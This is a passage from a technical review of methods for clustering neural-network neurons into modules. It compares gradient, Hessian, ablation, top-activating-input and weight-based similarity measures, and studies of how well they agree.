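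Setting negative cosines to 0 does not fully explain the low share of opposing pairs. The standard methods also keep the signs, but they produce groups of very uneven size, and a huge group is bound to contain many opposing pairs. When Arora and colleagues kept their own similarity scores but used the plain graph Laplacian instead of a version normalized by each neuron's total similarity, the share of opposing pairs with 64 groups rose from 0.0% to 11.7%. A similarity of 0 gives the algorithm no reason to put two neurons together, but they can still end up in the same large leftover group or be linked through a third neuron.

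### Interaction is different from similarity

The remaining gradient-based measure uses second derivatives of the loss L, collected in a table called the Hessian:

Hessian similarity = | average over inputs of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Each entry measures interaction, the rate at which neuron i's effect on the loss changes as neuron j's activation rises. If L = −(h₁ + h₂), the two neurons have identical effects, but the entry is 0 because neither effect depends on the other neuron's activation. If L = −h₁h₂, the entry is −1, or 1 in absolute value. When h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, raising h₁ lowers this loss and raising h₂ does nothing. One neuron acts as a gate for the other, so they interact strongly but have different effects. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives the same rule for larger parts of a network, that the mixed second derivative is zero where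 two parts add and can be nonzero where they combine nonlinearly.

The argument for using second derivatives to group neurons comes from Lipson's *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, a paper about evolved and engineered designs. Lipson defines functional modularity as the structural localization of function. To test a chunk of a system for it, one measures how much the system's function depends on the chunk's elements, and then how much that dependence depends on elements outside the chunk. The more it does, the less localized the chunk's function is. The first measurement is a first derivative and the second is a second derivative, so a module is a set of elements with large second derivatives between its members and small ones between members and outside elements. Lipson's example is a car's carburetor, which an engineer can swap for a newer one without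 affecting the rest of the engine system.

Lipson takes second derivatives of a design's fitness with respect to its parameters. Lange and colleagues take second derivatives of the loss with respect to neurons' activations. It would be a stretch to call the result a similarity measure in the ordinary sense, since the parts of a carburetor depend on each other but aren't alike.

 The argument supports grouping neurons so that the groups work independently of one another, whatever the neurons inside each group do.

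In ReLU networks like those of Lange and colleagues, though, interaction and similarity partly coincide. Apart from the kinks where a neuron switches on or off, the outputs of such a network are linear in the activations of any hidden layer, so all the curvature comes from the loss:

∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ = uᵢᵀ M uⱼ

where M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, M is the identity matrix and the expression is just uᵢ · uⱼ, the same product that output sensitivity uses. For a classifier's usual loss, M depends on the probabilities and shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain. In the "are"/"is" example, it gives the two neurons the highest possible normalized score, although their output sensitivity is 0.

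### When a gradient misjudges an ablation

Instead of estimating effects with gradients, a researcher can measure them by ablating a neuron and recording how the outputs change:

Δᵢ(x) = (outputs with hᵢ set to 0) − (original outputs)

One can compare two such lists by their cosine, or by distance, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does:

error = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² / Σ ‖Δᵢ‖²

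where the sums run over inputs. If Δⱼ points the same way as Δᵢ at half the size, the error is 0.25 and the cosine is 1. With the neurons swapped the error is 1, so a clustering method that expects symmetric scores would need some average of the two.

The difficulty is cost. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons separately takes that many runs for a single prompt. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

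Δᵢ(x) ≈ −hᵢ(x) uᵢ(x)

This is the contribution list with its sign reversed. It is exact if the outputs change linearly as the activation falls to zero, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 changes F from 1 to 0. One remedy is to average the gradient along the path from one state to the other, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes for connections inside language models. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct change in F of 1.

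Gradients can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of swapping activations and found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. A third problem is that a neuron's effects can cancel, since it may push an output up directly while also driving later parts of the network that push it down. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradient estimates missed components whose direct effect was 5 to 12 times their total effect, so a modest error in estimating either the direct or the indirect effect could hide the total.

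How much this matters varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), gradient estimates correlated with measured effects at 0.95 in one robot-control model and 0.09 in another. The gradients alone don't show which case applies, so it is worth ablating at least a sample of neurons as a check. *RelP* (2025) found that its modified gradients matched measured effects more closely than plain gradients did across eight language models, and Arora and colleagues use this version to compute their contributions.

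Some of these errors don't affect clustering. If a neuron's gradient is too small by the same factor for every output, its cosine with another neuron doesn't change. Errors do matter when the gradient misses some routes to the output but not others, because that changes the direction of the list, or when the gradient is zero, because then there is no direction to compare.

Ablating single neurons can miss redundancy, as with the six "an" neurons. Suppose an output equals h₁ + h₂ but can't exceed 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. The gradients and the Hessian entry are also 0 here. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a real case in which removing single units changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Removing the direction they share from the layer's output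 raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

One can detect redundancy in a pair by ablating both neurons together and subtracting the two separate effects:

interaction = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

In the example, this is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. This quantity is the large-step counterpart of the Hessian. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could measure it for every pair.

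### The same feature, removed in many contexts

All of these measures assume that a neuron's effects are stable enough to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction is a feature, with a strength that depends on the input. Researchers often find features easier to interpret than neurons.

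Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes a feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. The model was Gemma-2-2B, and the features came from three types of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, applied to the model's state after layer 12. For each context, they rebuilt the state from its features with and without that feature, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and subtracted one set of output scores from the other. Using the rebuilt state both times keeps the autoencoder's errors from counting as effects of the feature.

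The researchers then computed the average cosine between the changes in output scores caused by removing a feature in different contexts. The average is 1 if every removal changes the scores in the same direction, and about 0.5 if half the removals change them in one direction and half in a second, unrelated direction. A feature needed an average of at least 0.80 to count as having one consistent direction. Features below this threshold could still have effects confined to a few directions.

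Hoang and colleagues compared fact-like features, which they call "value-like", with copying-like features, which they call "pointer-like". The value-like features help determine which country the model associates with a city. The pointer-like features are active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as repeating a word from an earlier sequence or applying a made-up rule. One of these tasks, translation, also uses stored knowledge.

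| Features | Number assessed | One consistent direction | A few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-like, ReLU autoencoder | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| Fact-like, TopK autoencoder | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Fact-like, Matryoshka autoencoder | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |
| Copying-like, all three | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.3% |

A single consistent direction is very rare for both kinds, but fact-like features are far more likely to have effects confined to a few directions (last column). This makes sense because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different scores each time. Copying-like features can still be important. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy on a label-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

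The contrast between fact-like and copying-like features is less certain than the rarity. More than half of the fact-like features and two-thirds of the copying-like ones fit none of the patterns that the method tests for. Among the rest, about 43% of the fact-like features have a few directions, compared with about 4% of the copying-like ones. But Hoang and colleagues selected the copying-like features for being active whatever the answer was, which makes varied effects more likely. The results also come from one layer of one fairly small model.

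Neurons could easily have the same problem. Removing a neuron, like removing a feature, changes the model's state along a fixed direction, and later layers determine how that change affects the output. If the effect varies with context, the neuron has no single effect to group it by.

It may still be possible to group such neurons by comparing their effects on each input. Suppose neurons P and Q each raise the score of whichever of three words the model should copy, while neuron R always raises all three scores by a third as much. Averaged over the three cases, P, Q and R have identical effects, so clustering by average effect would group them together. Output sensitivity multiplies two neurons' effects on each input before averaging. After normalization, P and Q score 1, while P and R score 0.58. P and Q share a rule for which word's score to raise, but a dataset in which the answer is always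 "apple" would not distinguish that rule from a preference for "apple".

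## How are neurons grouped by the inputs that excite them most?

To guess what a neuron in an image classifier does, researchers often look at the images that excite it most. If those images all show dog faces for two different neurons, the neurons seem to belong together, however they respond to the rest of the dataset. Grouping neurons by the inputs that excite them most automates this comparison. It requires a way to find those inputs for each neuron and a way to measure how similar two neurons' inputs are.

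### Finding the preferred inputs

Feature visualization creates an input by optimization. It starts from random noise x and repeatedly changes x a little in the direction that raises the neuron's activation:

x ← x + (step size) × ∂hᵢ/∂x

Without further constraints, an image optimized to excite a neuron is often a noisy pattern in which a person can't recognize anything. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step. It generates several images per neuron because different random starts can lead to different images.

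The same procedure can produce one image that excites a whole group. Hod and colleagues did this in 2021, but only to score groups they had already formed from weights or correlations.

The alternative is to run the network on a dataset and keep the inputs that activate each neuron most. These real inputs are easier to interpret than optimized ones, but they can only show what the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to *Star Wars* in a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet images are misleading, while the optimized image reveals the theme.

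The image that excites a neuron most can also mislead. The top image for the "Siberian husky" output of the classifier ResNet18 belongs to the class "dogsled", apparently because several dogs in one picture excite the neuron more than one dog does. Bykov and colleagues therefore divide the dataset into blocks and take the top image from each.

### Counting shared images

The simplest comparison counts how many top images two neurons share. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, applied it to InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. For each neuron they took the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that produced the highest activation anywhere in its grid. They scored pairs of neurons in the same layer by

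similarity = (images in both lists) / (images in either list)

Two neurons that share 100 of their 200 images score 100/300 = 0.33. Two lists of 200 images chosen at random would share about 0.03 images on average, so even a small overlap is informative.

To avoid comparing every pair, Park and colleagues use a randomized procedure that puts two neurons with similarity s in the same group with probability

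1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

This comes to about 86% for neurons that share 36 images and 3% for neurons that share 10. This first pass is loose and would probably group car neurons with road neurons, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs.

A second pass therefore compares where in the image the neurons are active. For a given image, it divides the number of grid locations where both neurons are active by the number where at least one is. A ratio of 0.8 gives the pair about an even chance of staying together. The procedure tries up to 100 images per group and needs only one success.

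Location helps with the problem of common topics, since a car and the road under it mostly occupy different places. But it can split groups that a person might want to keep. The first pass grouped InceptionV1 neurons that detect curves of different orientations, and the second separated them because they are active in different parts of the image. Someone looking for the network's curve detectors would prefer the first result.

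Park and colleagues tested their groups on 244 online workers. In each task, a worker saw image patches for six neurons, usually five from one group plus a random intruder, and selected the ones that belonged together. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for the automatic groups and 6.1% for groups the researchers had picked by hand. When all six neurons were random, the error rate was 30.6%. Workers also described the automatic groups fairly consistently.

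So the images in each group look alike to people. This doesn't show that the neurons do the same job, because the workers judged the same kind of evidence that the algorithm used to form the groups. The study also doesn't compare these groups with groups based on weights or correlations.

### Judging the images with a second model

Two dog-face neurons might share no top images at all, if one responds most to beagles and the other to terriers. A second model can recognize that the two sets are similar. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take about 30 top images per neuron and crop each one to the part that excites the neuron. They then feed the crops to a model such as CLIP, which turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding. Writing F(x) for the embedding of crop x,

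eᵢ = average of F(x) over neuron i's crops

similarity = cosine of eᵢ and eⱼ

Cropping serves the same purpose as Park and colleagues' second pass. A nose neuron and an eye neuron both respond to photographs of faces, so their activations correlate strongly, but their crops show different parts of the face. Dreyer and colleagues used k-means on the embeddings to sort the 2,048 neurons in a layer near the end of a ResNet50 classifier into 160 clusters. When they instead matched these neurons to text labels, 146 were labeled "dog".

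To check the similarity score, the researchers showed people three sets of ten images, two from the same neuron and the third from another neuron chosen at random. People identified the odd set 85.6% of the time, even after the researchers had dropped nearly half of the results as unreliable. Comparing embeddings identified it more than 97% of the time, which shows that a neuron's embedding depends little on which of its top images are used. This task is much easier than deciding whether two different neurons detect the same thing, because two random neurons usually have very different images.

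If the second model gives nearly the same embedding to two kinds of image, the clustering will merge neurons that the original network keeps apart. A model that ignored orientation would put all the curve detectors in one cluster. For a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues switched to a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. They warn that some specialized fields have no suitable model, and that the second model may have biases of its own.

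They measured how much the version of CLIP affects the labels, but not how much it affects the groups. They scored each label by generating pictures of it and measuring how strongly the neuron responded, on a scale from 0 for the weakest response among the available labels to 1 for the strongest. The average score was 0.49, 0.52 or 0.54, depending on the version of CLIP. Changing the phrase around each label, such as adding "a photograph of", changed the average by about as much. The effect on groups could be larger or smaller, since two models might produce mostly the same labels but place different neurons close to each other.

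A more direct test is to build the similarity matrix with several models and compare the results, as *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. It represents each neuron by its top images, encoded in several ways, including an image model's embeddings, a text model's embeddings of captions, and the recorded activity of the other neurons. It then correlates the resulting matrices.

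*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses additional models to generate text descriptions of what each neuron detects. It then groups neurons whose descriptions have a similarity of at least 0.8, so errors in the descriptions carry over into the grouping. *NeurFlow* (2025) sorts each neuron's preferred images by theme before grouping the neurons, so that a neuron with several kinds of preferred input isn't reduced to one average.

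Even a perfect judge of image similarity could group together neurons with different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a boarfish, which look similar but could play very different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Trying each neuron on the other's inputs

Bykov and colleagues avoid a second model by using the network's own responses. For neurons i and j, they average both activations over i's preferred inputs, which gives a list of two numbers, and do the same for j's preferred inputs. The extreme-activation distance depends on the angle between the lists:

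distance = √((1 − cosine) / 2)

In the four-neuron network, suppose A's optimized input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and C's is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. A and C then have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 and their distance is 0.71. When A is compared with B, both lists are (1, 1), so their distance is 0. This matches the grouping by shared inputs.

Real inputs give a different answer if x1 and x2 correlate at 0.9, as in the earlier example. If both follow bell curves, inputs with x1 = 3 have an average x2 of 2.7, so the lists for A and C are (3, 2.7) and (2.7, 3). Their cosine is 0.994 and their distance is only 0.05. In this setting, the measure exaggerates the correlation between the inputs: a correlation of 0.9 gives a cosine of 0.994, and 0.5 gives 0.8.

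A layer-wise version replaces the two-number lists with the average responses of every neuron in the layer. Bykov and colleagues tested both versions on output neurons, because each has a known class name. They correlated the distances between neurons with four measures of the distance in meaning between class names, three from the WordNet dictionary and one from word vectors. The table shows the average correlations.

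| Distance between neurons | Eight ImageNet networks | Eight CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation over all images | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation over all images | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Real preferred inputs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Real preferred inputs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Optimized inputs, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Optimized inputs, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The pairwise version with real inputs beats ordinary correlation by only 0.02, so most of the advantage comes from using the whole layer's responses. A similar correlation method could compare two neurons' lists of correlations with every neuron in the layer, but the study doesn't include that test.

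The real inputs may also not have been very extreme. Bykov and colleagues used blocks of 200 images, and each ImageNet class makes up one image in a thousand, so about four in five blocks contain no image of a given class. In such a block, the top image for "Siberian husky" has to show something else, perhaps another breed of dog. This would make neurons for related classes look alike, which raises the score on this test. Agreement with the class names was best with blocks of only 50 images. The results therefore only weakly support judging neurons by their highest activations, and they may not carry over to hidden neurons, which have no class names to check against.

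Distances based on neurons' preferred inputs were better than ordinary correlation at finding unusual neurons. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on both everyday photographs and handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit outputs using only the pairwise distances. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distances scored 0.90 with real inputs and 0.89 with optimized ones, while correlation scored 0.80.

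**Limits of optimized inputs.** Optimized inputs agreed better with the class names when the optimizer ran for more steps, and the number of steps mattered much more than the number of images per neuron. With too few steps, the distance partly reflects unfinished images. Bykov and colleagues also standardize activations when they use real inputs, but can't do so without a dataset. Adding a constant 10 to the activations of both A and C would change their lists to (11, 10) and (10, 11) and reduce the distance from 0.71 to 0.05, although the neurons would still respond to different inputs.

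### Away from the peaks

Correlation compares two neurons' activations on every input, while comparing preferred inputs uses only the few that excite each neuron most, so two neurons can be very similar by one measure and hardly similar by the other. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images in a dataset have a watermark. Two neurons both output 10 on those 50 images, and their outputs on the rest vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The neurons have the same top 50 images, but their correlation is 0.09.

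Now suppose that two neurons have identical activations on all but 100 images, and that these activations again have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On the other 100 images, one neuron outputs 10 for the 50 pictures of cats and the other outputs 10 for the 50 pictures of dogs. They share no top images, but their correlation is 0.91.

In both examples the peaks account for only about 9% of each neuron's variance. The next layer also receives the rest, so a group based on peaks could miss most of what its neurons contribute. Grouping by peaks works better if the neurons are inactive on most inputs. Bykov and colleagues similarly say that ignoring the inputs that moderately excite or suppress a neuron is an oversimplification, but that it does less harm when activations can't be negative, as after a ReLU.

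They also found a real case like the watermark example. The "broom" and "safe" outputs of ResNet18 respond to some of each other's top images, which have a watermark in common. Grouping the two neurons would help someone find where the network relies on watermarks but would mislead someone who wants to know which objects the network treats as similar.

Counting shared top images also can't distinguish opposite neurons from unrelated ones. If one neuron is the exact negative of another, the two have no top images in common, just like two unrelated neurons. Correlation can distinguish these cases, and so can the extreme-activation distance, which is 1 for exact opposites and 0.71 for neurons that don't respond to each other's inputs at all.

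## How much do the groupings disagree, and why?

Constructed examples show that two criteria can disagree, but not how much they do in networks trained on a real task. Lange and colleagues measured this by clustering the same neurons with eight similarity measures and comparing the resulting partitions. They used four basic measures:

| | Covariance type | Gradient type |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Covariance of the activations | Input sensitivity |
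| Downstream | Hessian of the loss | Output sensitivity |

The Hessian is in the covariance column because it is closely related to how the gradients of the loss vary together across inputs. Each measure has a raw and a normalized version, which makes eight versions in total. Normalizing divides a pair's score by the geometric mean of the two neurons' self-similarities, which turns covariance into the absolute value of the correlation.

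Lange and colleagues trained the networks to classify MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and ten outputs. They used 30 regularization settings, which are meant to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Nine settings varied the strength of weight decay (an L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights), seven varied an L1 penalty (on their absolute values), and 14 varied the dropout probability between 5% and 70%. They trained nine networks per setting, 270 in all, and kept the 249 that classified at least 80% of test images correctly. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks with random weights.

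For each layer and each measure, Lange and colleagues computed the similarity matrix on test images and searched for the partition with the highest Q. This partition rarely had more than six groups. In the published version, they added 45 wider networks (two layers of 256 neurons) and 45 deeper ones (five layers of 64).

### Scoring the agreement

To compare partitions, they used a score from Gates, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy*. The general method imagines a walker who starts at one neuron, hops at random among neurons that share a group with it, and now and then returns to the start. The score compares how often the walker visits each neuron under the two partitions. This also works when groups overlap or are nested. When every neuron has exactly one group, the formula reduces to something simple. If neuron i is in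 group A in one partition and in group B in the other, then

agreement for neuron i = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in the larger of A and B)

and the score for the two partitions is the average over all neurons. Identical partitions score 1.

In the four-neuron network, neuron A is grouped with B in one partition and with C in the other. The two groups share only A, so A's agreement is 1/2. The other three neurons also have an agreement of 1/2, so the overall score is 0.5. Yet the adjusted Rand index for these partitions is −0.5, the lowest possible value.

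The difference arises because element-centric similarity has no correction for chance. Two random splits of 64 neurons into two equal groups score 0.51 on average. With four groups the average is 0.29, and with eight it is 0.22. Gates and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since two random partitions with the same number and sizes of groups do have something in common. They also object that a correction for chance depends heavily on the choice of random model. But without one, a score of 0.3 could reflect meaningful agreement if the partitions have many groups, or only chance if they have few. Lange and colleagues found qualitatively the same results with several other scores.

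A low score can also occur when the underlying matrices don't differ, because one matrix may have several equally good partitions. Suppose six neurons form a ring and each is similar only to its two neighbors. Cutting the ring into two groups of three gives Q = 0.17, the highest possible value, wherever the cuts fall. Two such partitions, with the cuts shifted by one neuron, have an element-centric similarity of only 0.56.

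At a reviewer's suggestion, Lange and colleagues therefore added a transfer test. They took the best partition for measure 1 and computed its Q on the matrix of measure 2, did the reverse, and averaged:

transferability = [Q(matrix 1, partition 2) + Q(matrix 2, partition 1)] / 2

This value is 0.17 for the ring, so the disagreement there is harmless, but it is −0.5 for the four-neuron network, so that disagreement is real.

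### What agreed and what didn't

Eight measures make 28 pairs, and Lange and colleagues compared all 28 in every layer of every network.

| Measures compared | Number of pairs | Agreement in trained networks | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both upstream | 6 | Usually good | Agreement between different measures appears only with training |
| Both downstream | 6 | Usually good | Much of the agreement is there before training |
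| One upstream, one downstream | 16 | Low | Rises slightly |

The transfer test confirmed the overall pattern, and the division between the two families also appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

The agreement within families is a little less impressive than it looks in the table, because two of the six pairs in each family compare the raw and normalized versions of the same measure, and normalizing generally made little difference. Covariance-type and gradient-type measures differed moderately, even within a family.

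Agreement also depended on regularization, which the averages don't show. With weak regularization, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another, and their agreement became strong only as regularization increased. If covariance and input sensitivity produce different groups, it isn't surprising that neither matches output sensitivity, and the cause may simply be that the layer has no clear upstream groups. The strongest evidence for a real split between the families therefore comes from the more heavily regularized networks, where the measures within each family agree.

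Even there, Lange and colleagues found an exception. Under a strong L1 penalty, upstream and downstream partitions agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measure was not normalized. They call this curious and don't explain it. A strong L1 penalty may leave many neurons with almost no influence. Those neurons' raw upstream and downstream scores would then both be close to zero, but normalizing would scale their tiny downstream similarities up to full size. If so, the agreement reflects which neurons are nearly dead and is weak evidence about function.

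### Groups in a network that has learned nothing

It seems odd that downstream measures should agree on groups in an untrained network. Two simple calculations make it less so. (Lange and colleagues don't make this argument.)

One concerns the two measures. As described earlier, the Hessian of a ReLU network is uᵢᵀ M uⱼ, where uᵢ lists the effects of neuron i on the outputs and M depends on the predicted probabilities. An untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1. In that case,

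uᵢᵀ M uⱼ ≈ (1/10) × Σₖ (uᵢₖ − mean of uᵢ)(uⱼₖ − mean of uⱼ)

where k runs over the ten outputs. Apart from the factor of 1/10, this is the product that output sensitivity uses, after subtracting each neuron's average effect on all ten outputs. The two measures are nearly the same measure before training, so they naturally give similar groups.

Two lists of n random weights have, by chance, a cosine of roughly 1/√n in size. For the ten outgoing weights of a neuron in the last hidden layer, that is 0.32, large enough to form groups by accident. For the 784 incoming weights of a neuron in the first hidden layer, it is 0.04, so input sensitivity shows almost no similarity between neurons there. Covariance can still be high because neighboring pixels are correlated, but it then reflects the pixels more than the weights. The upstream measures therefore have little basis for agreement until training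 gives the incoming weights some structure. Weight decay should help by shrinking the random part that training doesn't use.

Lange and colleagues found about as many groups in untrained networks as in trained ones, and suggest that having two to six groups is a property of MNIST. The same reasoning casts doubt on this, because output sensitivity in the last hidden layer depends only on the outgoing weights. In an untrained network those weights are random and don't depend on MNIST, so the number of groups in that layer must come from the method and the size of the layer.

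### Dropout makes copies

Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised Q more than the other two kinds of regularization did, especially for upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Weight decay also raised Q, although they had expected it not to, and the L1 penalty had surprisingly little effect.

Q can rise because a layer splits into more groups or because the contrast between groups grows. The number of groups hardly changed with dropout, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the contrast had grown because neurons within a group had become near-copies of one another. They suggest that this helps the network because, when dropout switches off one neuron, a near-copy can supply similar information to the next layer.

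One can put a number on the benefit. Suppose a neuron contributes an amount c to an output. Dropout sets the neuron to zero with probability p and otherwise scales it up by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average contribution at c but adds noise with a variance of

c² × p / (1 − p)

If m copies each contribute c/m instead, their noise partly averages out and the variance is m times smaller. With p = 0.5 and c = 1, the variance is 1 for one neuron and 0.06 for 16 copies combined. This variance adds to the expected squared error, so training that reduces the error favors copies.

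Copies can raise Q a great deal without adding any functions. Take a layer with k groups of m neurons, a similarity of s inside groups and t between them. Then

Q = (m − 1)s / [(m − 1)s + (k − 1)mt] − 1/k

For 64 neurons in four groups, with s = 0.4 and t = 0.2, Q is 0.13. If the neurons in each group become near-copies and s rises to 0.9, Q rises to 0.33, even though there are still four groups.

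Groups found by correlation don't have to do separate jobs. Suppose a layer has four groups, each made up of 16 exact copies of one feature, so that it in effect has four neurons. If the four features are uncorrelated, Q computed from correlations is 0.75, the maximum for four groups. But if every output is a sum or difference of all four features, disabling any one group disrupts every output. Lange and colleagues likewise write that this kind of rise in Q has little to do with the common-sense meaning of a module.

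They mention that an earlier study of network weights also found that dropout makes networks easier to cluster, and that copying may be the reason. Anyone comparing the Q of two networks should therefore check whether both were trained with the same amount of dropout.

The effect was much weaker in the wider networks, relative to the other kinds of regularization. In those networks, a stronger L1 penalty did seem to raise Q for downstream measures, as Lange and colleagues had originally predicted, but increasing it slightly further made the networks fail at the task. In the deeper networks, dropout raised upstream Q most in the early layers and downstream Q most in the late layers. If the two families measured the same property, their scores should rise most in the same layers.

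### Why a linear network should make the two sides agree

Low agreement is more puzzling than it looks, because in one simple case training changes upstream and downstream similarity by exactly the same amount. The case is a linear network with one hidden layer,

h = Wx, y = Vh

in which row i of W holds neuron i's incoming weights wᵢ and column i of V holds its outgoing weights vᵢ. The table of upstream dot products wᵢ · wⱼ is WWᵀ, and the table of downstream dot products vᵢ · vⱼ is VᵀV.

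Let the network learn by gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On a single input, write e for the list of rates at which the loss changes with each output. If the loss is half the squared error, e is just the output minus the target. The gradients of the loss are

∂L/∂V = e hᵀ

∂L/∂W = Vᵀe xᵀ

and gradient flow moves the weights in the opposite direction:

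dV/dt = −e hᵀ

dW/dt = −Vᵀe xᵀ

The product rule gives the change in each table. For the upstream table, using Wx = h,

d(WWᵀ)/dt = −Vᵀe xᵀWᵀ − Wx eᵀV = −(Vᵀe hᵀ + h eᵀV)

and for the downstream table,

d(VᵀV)/dt = −h eᵀV − Vᵀe hᵀ = −(Vᵀe hᵀ + h eᵀV)

The two are equal on every input, so they are equal on average over the training set. The difference between the tables therefore never changes:

WWᵀ − VᵀV = C, where C depends only on the initial weights

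Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that this holds for any two successive layers with no nonlinearity between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

If the initial weights are tiny, C is tiny too, and the two tables end up almost identical. Any clustering method would then find the same groups from either. The four-neuron network, in which they differ as much as possible, could not arise this way. With the same inputs and outputs, training from tiny weights could instead lead to something like this (up to the scale of the weights):

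A = B = x1

C = D = x2

y1 = (A + B + C + D)/2

y2 = (A + B − C − D)/2

This network computes the same sum and difference as before, but A and B now have the same outgoing weights as well as incoming ones. Both criteria group the neurons as {A,B} and {C,D}. So the disagreement in the original example comes from its particular weights, not from the task.

With larger initial weights, upstream and downstream groupings can disagree even when training changes both similarities equally. Suppose two pairs of neurons both start with an upstream dot product of 0, while their downstream dot products start at 0.3 and −0.4 by chance. If training adds 0.5 to all four dot products, both pairs have an upstream score of 0.5, but their downstream scores are 0.8 and 0.1. A clustering algorithm would then treat the pairs as equally similar based on upstream scores, but only the first pair as similar based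 on downstream scores. If training added 5 instead of 0.5, the initial differences would hardly matter.

Weight decay removes those differences gradually. It adds −λW to the change in W and −λV to the change in V, which gives

dC/dt = −2λC, so C(t) = C(0) × exp(−2λt)

where t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, t is 1,000. A decay strength λ of 0.00001 then shrinks C by only 2%, while 0.001 shrinks it by 86%. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove a general version of this for gradient flow. Every quantity that training conserves without weight decay has a counterpart with weight decay, and in the networks they study the original quantity is zero once training reaches an optimum.

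### What the ReLU changes

With a ReLU between the layers, only the diagonal of the law survives. Du and colleagues proved that gradient flow keeps

‖wᵢ‖² − ‖vᵢ‖²

constant for each neuron, so neurons that gain large incoming weights also gain large outgoing ones. According to Marcotte and colleagues, an earlier proof shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer generally conserves nothing else, apart from quantities one can compute from these differences. They extend the result to convolutional layers, which have one such law per channel, and to the ReLU blocks of deeper networks.

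The diagonal holds only self-similarities, which Lange and colleagues remove before clustering. The surviving law thus places no direct constraint on the groups.

It is worth working out where the law for pairs fails. Leave out the biases, and let zᵢ = wᵢ · x be neuron i's value before the ReLU. Let bᵢ = vᵢ · e be the rate at which the loss would change if the neuron's activation rose. On a single input, the two dot products change at these rates:

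| Active neurons | Change in wᵢ · wⱼ | Change in vᵢ · vⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −(bᵢzⱼ + bⱼzᵢ) | −(bᵢzⱼ + bⱼzᵢ) |
| Only i | −bᵢzⱼ | −bⱼzᵢ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

So the law fails only on inputs where exactly one of the two neurons is active. If each neuron is active on a random half of the inputs, the law fails on half the dataset.

The middle row implies that when two neurons promote the right answer on different inputs, training makes them less similar upstream and more similar downstream. Examples are the two closing-parenthesis neurons from earlier, or two neurons that detect different ways of writing a 7. When only neuron i is active, zᵢ is positive and zⱼ is negative. Raising either activation would lower the loss, so bᵢ and bⱼ are both negative. The upstream dot product therefore changes by −bᵢzⱼ, which is negative, and the downstream one by −bⱼzᵢ, which is positive.

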